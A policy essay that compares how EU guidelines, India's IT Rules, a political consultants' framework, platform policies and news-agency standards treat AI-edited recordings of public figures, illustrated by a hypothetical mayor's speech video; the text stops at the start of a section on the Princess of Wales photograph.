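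The deployer's intentions do not matter, so the rule covers edits that mislead by accident as well as those meant to deceive. The Commission does not judge by an average viewer, so an office that can foresee children, elderly people or others who know little about AI watching a video may have to label it even if only they would take it for real. This fits the mayor's Spanish dub, whose viewers include recent arrivals who do not know that the mayor speaks no Spanish. The July text also lets deployers take account of settings where nobody expects authenticity, such as a film with special effects, and does not require them to allow for reposts to audiences they could not reasonably foresee.

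Minor changes to genuine material usually fall outside the definition of a deep fake. In July the Commission added "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" to its list of changes that may be too minor to count, along with removing a passer-by, though it still wants deployers to consider the context. It also added an example that is hard to reconcile with this leniency, in which an AI-generated picture of a product is a deep fake if it misleads buyers by making the product look more appealing than it is. One difference is that the product picture is wholly generated, and another may be that people pay for products, although voters also rely on pictures when they choose a mayor.

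The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on July 20, 2026. The guidelines' web page, last updated on November 5, gives August 2 as the date the duties began to apply. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, but deployers got no extra time for labels. Deep fakes made before August 2 do not have to be labeled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses.

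### India's rules

India's government announced changes to its rules for online services on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). The changes introduce the term "synthetically generated information" for sound, pictures or video created or altered by computer so that it seems real, and that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition excludes text but includes anything "algorithmically" modified, which could describe an ordinary colour filter, so its scope depends heavily on what the rules exclude.

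Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) describes the exclusions from India's rules. "Routine or good faith editing", such as technical corrections, colour adjustment and compression, is excluded if it does not "materially alter the substance, context or meaning" of the original. In Mondaq's *Overview of the IT Intermediary Amendment Rules 2026*, the condition is that the editing does not "materially distort or misrepresent" the original, which sounds slightly more forgiving, since an edit can alter something without distorting it. A separate exclusion for accessibility covers translation and improvements to clarity, quality and searchability, provided that no material part of the underlying content changes. The rules also exclude the ordinary preparation of documents and training materials, provided that nobody creates a false record.

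The word "context" is useful in the test because it covers the borrowed shot of a nodding resident, which a test that mentioned only the speech's meaning might miss.

The translation exclusion is less clear. It covers subtitles, but whether it covers dubbing depends on what "material part" means. If it means a part that matters to the message, a faithful dub of the mayor's speech is exempt. If it means any substantial portion of the recording, no dub is exempt, because dubbing replaces the whole voice track.

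The phrase "good faith" makes the editor's intentions relevant again, after the European Commission had set them aside. But the exclusion covers editing that is routine *or* in good faith, so the editing may not need to be both. Suppose a press officer makes a routine colour adjustment to a video to hide how ill the mayor looks. Whether India's rules apply would then depend on whether the mayor's grey complexion was part of the video's "substance", and people could reasonably disagree about that.

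The duties fall on online services rather than on the mayor. Services that help people make or spread synthetic material must ensure it carries a clear, prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and check the answers. The government dropped an earlier proposal that visual labels cover at least a tenth of the picture. Freshfields adds that services offering the tools must take technical measures against content that falsely depicts people or events "in a manner likely to deceive". Labelling such a video would not exempt it from these measures.

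### The consultants' framework

The AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* is the purest version of the view. The association wrote it to judge the work of its own members, who make political messages for a living and would bear the burden of any duty to label them. The framework has no penalties and relies on members to apply it in good faith, and the association accepts that stricter laws take priority.

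A consultant following the AAPC's framework first asks whether the content implies that something happened, that someone said something or that someone was somewhere. If it implies no such factual claim, the framework treats it as argument and requires no disclosure. If it does, the consultant asks whether independent evidence, such as a public record or a news report, supports the claim. If so, disclosure is optional. If not, the consultant decides whether the content is itself "doing the work of evidence", as a photograph does when it seems to document an event. The AAPC tells consultants not to distribute content that does this, and to disclose if they are unsure.

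This would stop the mayor's office from enlarging the crowd. The video would be the only proof that the added people came, and they did not. Changing "hope to" to "will" would fail for the same reason. The AAPC is stricter here than the EU, since Article 50 only requires the office to label such a video, while the AAPC considers fabricated proof deceptive "whether or not it is labeled".

The worked scenarios do not always follow from the test. In one, a consultant uses AI to recreate a town hall meeting from news accounts. Independent evidence shows that the meeting took place, so disclosure should be optional under the test, and the association even mentions "visualizing a documented event" as an example. In the scenario, however, the association tells the consultant to label the result "Re-enactment", because viewers could mistake it for original footage. The scenario seems right to methodical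 readers of news video and the test seems wrong, since evidence that a meeting happened is not evidence that it looked like the recreation.

The scenarios also treat candidates and opponents differently. If a consultant makes an opponent look dishevelled in a photograph, the AAPC requires the label "Image altered", because the change implies something about the opponent's fitness or character that the consultant cannot prove. Making one's own candidate look healthier also implies something about fitness, but no scenario covers it. The association suggests the label "Image enhanced" for improvements in quality, but doesn't say when a flattering change becomes a substantive one. Every scenario that ends in a ban also concerns an opponent. As a consultants' group, the association has an interest in letting its members retouch pictures of their own candidates, but it may simply have written about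 the cases that cause the most public anger.

The association also exempts translation, which it lists among the routine enhancements that do not count as "material fabrication." It defines that term as changing information, including its tone or context, so that a reasonable viewer would take a different substantive meaning from it. A dub that makes the mayor's "hope to build" sound more definite meets that definition, so a translation should have to pass the same test as any other edit.

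### The mayor's requests under each test

None of these texts mentions the mayor's exact requests, so some entries below are guesses about how an official or consultant would apply the texts.

| Request | EU guidelines | India's rules | Consultants' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hum | No mark or label | Excluded | No disclosure |
| Cut the hesitations | Probably neither, unless the mayor's style changes | Excluded unless substance, context or meaning changes | Probably no disclosure, unless the change of tone alters the meaning |
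| Smooth skin and tired eyes | Neither if the change is cosmetic; a mark if it alters the face substantially | Excluded unless the change is material | Unclear; "Image enhanced" is available |
| Dub into Spanish | Mark, and probably label | Unclear | Probably no disclosure; "Translated" is available |
| "Hope to" becomes "will" | Mark and label | Label, or block as deceptive | Do not distribute |
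| Enlarge the crowd | Mark and label | Label, or block as deceptive | Do not distribute |

The dub's status is uncertain partly because the most relevant examples are about text. The Commission exempts translations of text, and the AAPC's scenario has a candidate's speech translated for a printed leaflet. Someone who reads a Spanish leaflet does not conclude that the candidate speaks Spanish, but someone who watches the dub might think the mayor does. The dub also contains realistic speech in the mayor's voice, which the Commission wants providers to mark.

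The clearest disagreement is over a cloned voice reading words that the speaker has approved. Suppose the mayor approves a script for a radio advertisement and a clone of the mayor's voice reads it. The AAPC covers this scenario and requires no disclosure, on the ground that the candidate approved the words and the clone only saves time. In the EU, the provider would have to mark the audio, and the mayor's office would probably have to label it. The European Commission's examples of deep fakes include cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff, even though the company presumably approved the avatar. India's rules seem to lead to a similar result, because their exclusion for editing does not seem to cover the clone's speech, which is not an edit of any underlying recording.

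The office might have one defence under the EU rules. The Commission does not count cloned voices for fictional characters as deep fakes when nobody is deceived about who is narrating. If radio listeners came to assume that clones read most political advertisements, they would no longer be deceived either. At present, someone who hears the mayor's voice on the radio probably thinks that the mayor recorded the advertisement. American consultants may also be covered by the EU duties, which the Commission says can apply to deployers abroad who post deep fakes on the open internet. Some US states also require disclosure of AI in political messages whether or not it deceives anyone.

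The Commission's exemption for assistive voices makes its position harder to explain. It exempts "customized neural voices" for people with disabilities because, it says, they do not alter the meaning. This would seem to include the clone that Jennifer Wexton used in Congress. But a clone that accurately reads a healthy mayor's script does not alter the meaning either, so if meaning were all that mattered, providers could leave both unmarked. The Commission must be considering something else, most likely the benefit to people who would otherwise struggle to speak, which is a good reason for the exemption but a separate one from meaning.

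The consultants' answer is reasonable for an advertisement about recycling dates. Listeners may wrongly believe that the mayor spent ten minutes in a studio, but few of them would care. If the mayor had had a stroke and spoke with difficulty, however, the same clone reading the same script would lead listeners to think that the mayor's speech was unimpaired. The voice would be misleading evidence about the mayor's health, even though the script never mentions health, and by the AAPC's own test the consultant should not distribute the advertisement. The AAPC reached "no disclosure" in its scenario by considering only the words. People may also care that the mayor took the trouble to say an apology or a message of condolence aloud.

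### Whether delivery is part of the meaning

An advertisement attacking Talarico is an unusually clear example of real words with a fabricated delivery. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts that, as Tuquero explains, he had written on the social network X. The likeness also added remarks that were not in the posts.

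The added remarks should count as deceptive under any version of the meaning view, because they are words that an opponent never said, which the AAPC tells its members not to distribute. The reading of the genuine posts is harder to judge. If the message consists of the words, the advertisement did not change it, and voters would have learned the same thing from a screenshot of the posts. A consultant could argue that the implied claim is that Talarico wrote the posts, and that the posts are independent evidence for it. But the video also implies that Talarico sat down and read them aloud in a particular tone, and there is no evidence for that because it never happened. The result under the framework depends on which claim the consultant chooses to test.

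Reading a post aloud also settles things that the text left open. It can make a joke sound like a serious belief, or an old post sound like something the candidate still thinks. Delivery is part of the meaning here because speakers use tone and emphasis to tell listeners how to take their words. If an editor made the mayor's sarcastic "wonderful idea" sound sincere, the message would be reversed even though the words stayed the same.

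Other features of delivery reveal something the speaker never meant to tell anyone. If the mayor pauses before stating the number of homes, a resident may reasonably take the pause as a sign of doubt. Removing the pause takes away that evidence without changing the meaning of the sentence, so the edit is harmless on a narrow reading of the meaning view. That seems wrong for recordings of politicians, because people watch them partly to judge whether the politicians believe what they are saying.

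The written tests differ in how they treat delivery. The European Commission includes "style" alongside meaning, and considers technical adjustments to a radio broadcast safe when they change neither the words nor the "way of speaking". The AAPC mentions tone only where it changes the substantive meaning. Freshfields' list of conditions for India includes neither tone nor style. California's campaign regulator, the FPPC, avoids the question in its regulation *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), which lists an appearance or voice "materially distinct from the unaltered media" separately from words the person did not say.

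A wider version of the view works better. Under it, an edit counts if it changes what a reasonable viewer would conclude about what the speaker said or did or what the speaker is like, even if the words keep their meaning. The choice of tool still doesn't matter, and removing the hum is still acceptable, but this version also covers the sarcastic remark, the stroke and, in some cases, the pause.

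The wider version is harder to apply because it depends on facts about viewers that an editor can only guess at. The mayor's staff may sincerely think a pause came from muddled notes, while a resident would hear doubt. But the staff decide what to edit, they want the mayor to look good, and once they publish the edited version, the resident may never learn there was a pause.

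## The view that every AI alteration should be disclosed

If the mayor's staff had to disclose every edit they made with AI, they would not need to guess what residents might infer from a missing pause. They could still remove the hum, smooth the mayor's skin and dub the speech, but they would have to tell the public each time.

One argument for the rule is that requiring disclosure only of edits that matter would leave editors to decide which ones do, and they are poor judges of their own edits. The staff want the mayor to look good, and because they have seen the raw recording, they cannot watch the edited one as a resident would. They also may not know everything their software did, for example if an upscaler changed a bystander's face.

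Viewers also care about different things, such as housing policy or the mayor's health, and no editor can foresee them all. If viewers know about the edits, they can decide for themselves which ones matter, and many seem to want to know. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users generally valued AI labels and wanted them on all AI-generated content, though people who want labels on generated videos may not want to be told when AI has removed hum from a recording.

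The third argument is that a simple rule is easier to enforce. "Did you use AI?" has a yes or no answer, whereas people can argue about what a reasonable viewer would conclude. Rijsbosch and colleagues faced this problem when they sorted social media posts using a detailed codebook based on the European Commission's guidelines. On about 450 posts, pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deep fake, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but the team still called the line between deep fakes and other posts "highly subjective".

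But the annotators did no better on the supposedly easy question of whether a post was generated or manipulated at all, agreeing 83% of the time, again with a kappa of 0.68. A rule that every AI alteration be disclosed is simple for the person who made the edit to apply, but compliance is hard to check from the finished video, so enforcement depends on honest declarations or on traces that the software leaves in the file.

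Limiting disclosure to AI alterations is also a problem, because misleading edits do not always involve AI. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), a Facebook user posted a clip in May 2023 of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had altered it with AI. The board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* describes its request that Meta cover such content "regardless of how it was created or altered", and label it rather than remove it unless it breaks another rule. Requiring disclosure of every alteration, whatever the tool, would cover the Biden clip, but it would also cover every video whose maker trimmed the ends, and a notice on nearly everything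 would not be much use.

### What the platforms require

None of the four big platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues compared in August 2026 applies the rule in full. The table combines their comparison with information from the platforms' own pages.

| Platform | What creators must declare | What they may leave undeclared | Where viewers find the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content generated or "meaningfully" altered with AI | Beauty filters, colour changes, upscaling, audio repair, dubs in one's own cloned voice | Below the video or on the Short; in the description for slight changes |
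| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Realistic video or audio created or altered digitally, with or without AI | Images | On the post; in its menu if Meta detects only an AI edit |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or significantly edited | Minor edits | On the video |
| X | Nothing, although X bans some kinds of manipulated media | Everything else | On the post |

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare when they use AI to make a real person appear to say something they did not say, or to alter footage of a real event. This covers the mayor's rewritten pledge and the enlarged crowd. The policy exempts edits that are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened", so it is closer to a test of whether an edit changes the meaning than to a duty to disclose everything. The exempt edits include upscaling,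 even though it can distort bystanders' faces.

The exemption for "cloning one's own voice" is easier to apply to a creator working alone than to a mayor with a press office. If an aide clones the mayor's voice for the office's channel, it is unclear whether the voice counts as the creator's own. YouTube's earlier wording, in *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, required creators to disclose clones of "someone else's voice", but the newer page omits that example. The earlier wording also covered alterations made with any editing tool, so YouTube has moved away from the Oversight Board's position and towards a rule about AI.

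Meta's wording is much broader. Meta may require a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that someone has "digitally created, modified or altered", and its help page lists no exemption for small edits to either. Read literally, this includes removing the hum. Meta's examples include a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, so the Spanish dub would probably need a label on Instagram, while YouTube seems to exempt it. Meta does not require people to declare altered images, so the mayor's office could post a still photograph of the enlarged crowd without disclosing the change. In paid political advertising, though, Meta requires advertisers to disclose digitally created or altered images as well as video and audio.

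TikTok's community guidelines, as recorded by the website ConductAtlas, require a label when someone uses AI "or editing" to depict people or scenes realistically. Creators can use TikTok's own label or add a caption, watermark or sticker. One difficulty in writing the policy was deciding which edits should count, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. TikTok's advertising rules, *Misleading and false content* (2025), treat "removing or modifying backgrounds" as a minor edit, along with noise removal and lighting adjustments. This is sensible for an advertiser who films a shoe on a kitchen table, but the background to a speech can include the audience, and an editor could claim that adding three hundred people to the hall was a minor edit. TikTok advises advertisers to add the label if they are unsure.

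Smaller platforms often have no such rule. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues, describing the same study, report that only 18 of the 40 used labels.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta came closer to labelling every AI alteration in May 2024, apparently without meaning to. It began labelling pictures "Made with AI" when people declared that they had used AI or when its systems detected a signal that editing software had left in the file. Photographers soon noticed the label on ordinary photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by the photography site PetaPixel, in which using Photoshop's generative fill on even a "tiny speck" triggered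 the label. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta says that the system flagged content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators.

Meta's "made with AI" label was false for a wedding photograph with one speck of dust removed. The signal behind it showed that somebody had used a generative tool, but the label described the whole picture as made with AI. A viewer who believed it would have been more wrong about the photograph than one who never saw the label.

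Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", which is so vague that it is hard to call false. On the mayor's video, it could mean that software had cleaned up the sound or changed the pledge. Meta now shows the label on the post if the file's signal shows that AI created the content. If the signal shows only that AI modified it, viewers have to open the post's menu to find out. This solved the photographers' problem. But enhanced recordings always start from real footage, so Meta's automatic system puts the label for the rewritten pledge in the same menu as the label for the missing speck. The pledge gets a visible label only if the office declares it.

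Few people are likely to look in the menu. In *Labeling AI Content*, Meta reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times and users clicked on it or took some other action more than 60 million times, or about once for every 17,000 displays. On Facebook, the rate was about one in 15,000. Meta counts a display whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone notices it, and the same person may see it hundreds of times a month. Even so, a disclosure that depends on a tap will reach a very small share of the audience.

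### How a file records an edit and loses the record

The signals platforms read are mostly provenance metadata. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. They show where and how someone made or edited a file and reveal tampering (Fortune, 2024).

When the mayor's staff save a video in software that supports the standard, the software adds an entry about the edit to the file's record. It also computes a short fingerprint of the file's contents and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later repaints a frame without adding an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches the contents. A platform that receives the file can check the signature, read the entries and decide whether to show a label.

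Content Credentials are hard to falsify but easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't keep them, and many programs that compress or convert video strip them out. A file without them looks like the great majority of files, which never had any. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) explains that labels can disappear when people upload content again or edit it elsewhere. The company responded by testing invisible watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the content itself. Only TikTok can read them, so they make its own labels more reliable but don't help Instagram or X.

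The platforms themselves remove much of the metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files, downloaded them again where they could, and found that most of the original signals had gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a record of its own label to the downloaded file. So even if the mayor's office posted the Spanish dub on Instagram with full credentials, a resident who downloaded it and posted it on X would probably pass on a file with few signals that X could read.

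Even an intact record lists edits without showing how they change the meaning. Deleting "um" and deleting "not" both appear as cuts. Metadata can show that someone replaced a second of the mayor's audio, but people need the original to tell whether the edit turned a hope into a promise. Metadata is still worth having, since it takes little effort to add and gives journalists a starting point. The AAPC, whose framework rejects generic AI labels, still recommends routinely attaching C2PA metadata, even to content that it thinks needs no visible label.

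### The EU's two icons

In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final text to June 10, 2026. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), providers who sign the code commit to making their machine-readable marks as hard to remove as they can and to offering a tool that detects them. Deployers commit to using an icon or label that people will notice immediately under normal conditions. They can add an audible notice, which would be useful for a radio advertisement.

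The second draft of the Code, from March 2026, proposed separate icons for generated and modified content. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, explains that "AI GENERATED" was for content that AI produced entirely, with no human-made elements and no human editorial control beyond the prompt, while "AI MODIFIED" was for human-made content partly altered with AI. A deployer could also combine a basic AI icon with its own wording, or with a second layer that viewers open to see what had changed and where. The final Code also includes standard icons, which Rijsbosch and colleagues would like the platforms to adopt.

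Separate icons for generated and modified media would have prevented much of the trouble with "Made with AI", because a retouched wedding photograph would clearly count as modified. They help much less with recordings of politicians. All six of the mayor's edits start from a genuine recording, so any that needed an icon would get the same one. A viewer who saw "AI MODIFIED" under the speech would know that it was not wholly synthetic, which they had probably assumed, but not whether to trust the number of homes, the face or the crowd. The optional second layer could tell them, but they would have to tap to see it, and judging by Meta's figures, few would.

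The visible icons apply only to deep fakes and some text on matters of public interest, so the Code does not require disclosure of every alteration either. But the draft encouraged a fuller record in the metadata, with the AI system, the time and the type of operation.

### What platforms label in practice

Labelling has improved since 2025, but much AI content still goes unlabelled. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content found on TikTok carried a label. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was only 3 of 13 posts.

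Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. They searched with words related to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and with words about AI, such as "deepfake". Of the 43 deep fakes found with the risk words, 14 (33%) had a platform label. Deep fakes found with the AI words had labels more often, perhaps because people who write "made with AI" in a caption are more willing to declare it. The median deep fake in the sample had 160,000 views.

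In a more controlled test on September 21, 2026, the team used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from an empty account with the standard settings. A day later, they checked for automatic labels.

| Platform | Uploads that received a label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
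| X | 7 of 17 |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect, so missing metadata did not cause most of the failures. TikTok and YouTube, for example, did not label the files from OpenAI's tools, although these carried verifiable C2PA records. The platforms could fix much of this by checking more consistently for signals they can already read.

Platforms probably label enhanced media less reliably than these results suggest. Every file in the upload test was wholly generated, and nobody had tried to hide it. A real speech with one replaced word is a much harder case. The manual study included partly altered posts, but its annotators relied mainly on what they could see and used sound only as supporting evidence, so they would easily have missed the mayor's new pledge. They also counted a post as manipulated only if they found clear signs of it. They found none, or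 could not decide, on five posts that already had an AI label. This slightly supports the case for labels, because a label based on a file's history can inform viewers about edits that even trained observers miss.

Platforms in the EU report removing synthetic media far more often than labeling it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict content. Sekwenz found about 153 million statements classed as synthetic media between September 25, 2023 and April 28, 2026. Platforms reported removing content in about 130 million of these, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) in 19 million, and adding a label in only about 1.42 million, or just under 1%.

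Sekwenz warns against concluding from these figures that platforms delete synthetic media and hardly ever label it. The database counts statements rather than separate items, it depends on how each company chooses to report, and a statement in this category does not prove that the company acted because the content was synthetic. The figures also leave out labels that platforms apply without filing a statement, and Meta's own numbers suggest that this happens constantly. Users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content in 29 days of October 2024, about 250 times the number of labelling statements from all companies in two and a half years. Meta's count is worldwide and the database is European, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap.

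Under a rule that covers every alteration, labels on harmless content are a problem as well as missing labels. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning but contained benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had no warning. Those warnings concerned a topic rather than AI, so the percentages do not apply to AI labels. The pattern is what one would expect when a system reacts to an easily detected feature, such as a word or a metadata entry, instead of to errors in the video.

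### Whether labels correct false beliefs

Experiments on labels have produced mixed results. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several that found labels helped people recognise AI content and could counter misinformation. Others found that labels did not undo the content's effects, and that they could reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading content that had no label. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is better evidence of how labels can go wrong than of how much harm they do.

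*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), one of the experimental papers in the review, reports the most awkward finding for people who want to solve the problem with disclosure. A deepfake can still influence viewers who have been warned about it. If the mayor's office labels the video with the enlarged crowd, a resident may read and accept the label but still come away feeling that the mayor is popular, because the picture of a full hall is more vivid than two words in the corner. Leaving the crowd unaltered would be better than labelling it, which supports the AAPC's ban on fabricated evidence, labelled or not.

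Labels can also create the opposite problem by lowering belief in truthful content. If the office removes the hum and discloses the edit, the residents have no false belief for the label to correct, but some may start to doubt a speech that the mayor really gave. The AAPC emphasises this problem, and its framework cites research by its own foundation, which found that generic AI labels erode trust in the messenger even when the content is truthful. The framework does not give the size of the effect or describe the sample, and an association of consultants has a strong interest in publicising such a result. But the academic research points the same way, which makes the finding more credible.

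A label on a genuine recording could also help the mayor escape responsibility. Sekwenz notes that politicians may dismiss authentic content as AI-generated. If every cleaned-up speech carries an AI notice, a mayor who regrets promising 500 homes can point to the notice and suggest that the software got the promise wrong.

Once viewers get used to seeing labels, they may take the absence of one as a sign that a video is real, and the more labels are missing, the more often they will be wrong. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) name this effect in the title of their study, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, two-thirds of the deep fakes in risky contexts had no platform label, so viewers who reasoned this way would often have been wrong. A universal rule makes the mistake easier to make. Viewers infer little from a missing label when labels are rare, but if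 the law requires one on every AI edit, they can reasonably assume that a video without one is untouched.

The burden then falls on honest people. Two 2026 studies in the same review found that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), YouTube promises that a label alone will not affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, but it cannot promise that viewers will disregard the label too. A mayor who declares the hum removal may lose some trust and viewers, while a rival who strips the metadata from a rewritten speech loses neither and may even gain from the missing label.

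Different wording on the label might reduce some of these drawbacks. Researchers distinguish labels that describe the process, such as "AI-modified", from labels that describe the harm, such as "misleading". A process label is easier to apply and harder to dispute, but the hum and the pledge would both get the same one. A harm label would go only on the pledge, but somebody would have to decide that the pledge was misleading. The mayor's staff would rarely decide this about their own video, so a platform or a regulator would have to, and the rule would no longer be as simple.

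The AAPC suggests a middle course, with labels such as "Translated", "Synthetic voice" and "Image enhanced". These describe the change neutrally and are more useful than "AI info". "Synthetic voice" on the Spanish dub would correct the mistake viewers are most likely to make. However, the person who picks the label still has an interest in how it sounds. "Image enhanced" is a weaker label because it makes the change sound like an improvement in quality, when the editor may have removed signs of illness.

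People who favour full disclosure can accept most of these criticisms and still defend a version of the rule that doesn't require an on-screen notice for every alteration. The mayor's office could reserve visible labels for edits that might change what residents conclude, and list all the others on its website with a link to the untouched recording. Few residents would open the list, but a local reporter or an opponent might, and the staff would know this when they decided whether to cut the pause. The link does more than a label to address the worry about editors judging their own work, because other people can compare the two versions. It would also work if an upload stripped the metadata, provided the office kept the phone video exactly as the phone recorded it.

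## The view that factual records should not be altered with generative AI

An untouched recording on the mayor's website helps only the people who look for it. News agencies, photojournalists and at least one court are stricter about recordings that serve as evidence. They want generative AI kept out of them, even when it would only make a blurred picture clearer, and they mostly don't think a label makes the edit acceptable.

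People who hold this view argue that a recording can become evidence of things nobody meant to record. A phone video of the mayor's meeting captures whoever is in the hall, including people the person filming never noticed. Months later, the video may settle a question nobody had thought of at the time, such as whether a certain councillor was in the back row. If the mayor's office has put the file through a generative upscaler, the face in the back row is partly a guess based on other people's faces. Labelling the video as AI-enhanced would not tell residents which details were guesses, so they could no longer rely on any of them.

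A recording can also outlast its label, so someone who finds the clip in an archive in thirty years may have only the picture. In a statement that appears in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, the National Press Photographers Association says photojournalists have a duty to preserve images "as a matter of historical record".

### What news agencies and photographers allow

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies pictures and video to other outlets, has had a rule like this since the early days of digital pictures. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) reproduces a 1990 AP policy stating that the agency "does not alter photographs". A similar AP text in Nieman Reports warns that people could misconstrue broad terms such as "enhancement", which were replacing darkroom terms.

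The table compares the current rules for photographs in AP's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) with those in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, which apply to a leading photojournalism contest.

| Edit | AP | World Press Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping; removing sensor dust | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adjusting colour and contrast | Allowed if minimal and true to the scene | Allowed unless colours change significantly or detail disappears |
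| Reducing noise with AI | Not named | Allowed within limits |
| Removing red-eye | Forbidden | Not named |
| Removing a mark from someone's skin | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enlarging with AI | Forbidden if it adds anything | Forbidden |
| Filling in part of a picture with generative AI | Forbidden | Forbidden |

AP's ban on using generative AI to add or subtract elements of its photos, video or audio follows from its older rule against altering them, as Barrett explains in *Standards around generative AI*. AP has since relaxed its approach to AI in other work. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists research, translation, transcription and headlines among the permitted uses, provided that a journalist reviews the output.

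Under AP's rules for sound, editors may remove pauses and stumbles from its own correspondents' reports, but they may not make cuts inside a newsmaker's soundbite. This makes sense, because a mayor's stumble over a housing figure may be part of the news in a way that a correspondent's stumble is not. But AP also lets editors shorten a newsmaker's "overly long pauses" with a manager's permission, and its video rules group such pauses with clicks and other technical faults. A long pause can be a sign of doubt, so even under this strict code editors can remove some evidence of it.

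An AP editor who received the mayor's phone video could remove the hum and perhaps shorten a very long pause. The editor could not smooth the mayor's skin, delete the "um"s, rewrite the pledge or enlarge the crowd, even if the changes were labeled.

AP does accept some alterations if they are disclosed. With a manager's approval, it distributes material in which a government has obscured somebody's face, provided that the caption or accompanying notes state who did it. Viewers can see where a blur is, and it gives them no false information about the face, but they can't tell which parts of a generated face came from the camera.

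World Press Photo treats entries as "visual documents", according to its page *Why manipulation matters*. Its ban on removing physical marks covers posed portraits as well as news pictures, so a photographer could not enter a portrait of a mayor with a scar retouched out. The organisers exclude any entry with added or removed content, but leave doubtful colour changes to a jury. Finalists must supply the file as the camera recorded it so that the organisers can check for changes, as World Press Photo's *Verification process* explains.

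In 2023 the World Press Photo contest planned to admit AI-generated images to one experimental category, but it reversed the decision within days of photographers' objections, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). The 2027 contest still bans AI-generated images, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

Documentary makers have more freedom, since they have long used re-enactment and animation to show events that nobody filmed. In their column for the International Documentary Association, anlen and Cizek accept these methods because viewers can usually tell that they are watching the filmmaker's version, whereas AI reconstruction hides this. They want filmmakers to disclose AI reconstruction, log each enhancement and separate restoration "for legibility" from reconstruction that alters meaning. They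 think a generated face matters far more than generated leaves. These are their proposals, not the association's rules. They are milder than AP's rules, since a filmmaker could apparently use a reconstructed face if the film made its origin clear.

None of these standards binds a mayor's office. AP can dismiss its own staff and World Press Photo can exclude an entry, but the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics is voluntary even for journalists. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the code's editors are revising it, with AI as the first reason. The standards start to matter to a public figure's staff when they want news organisations to use their pictures.

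### The Princess of Wales's photograph

A photograph that Kensington Palace released on March 10, 2024, conflicted with AP's rules. It showed Catherine, Princess of Wales, looking well with her three children. She had undergone abdominal surgery in January and had not appeared in public since Christmas Day, and people had gossiped about her health for weeks. The photograph had almost 50 million views on X by the end of the day, according to *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024).

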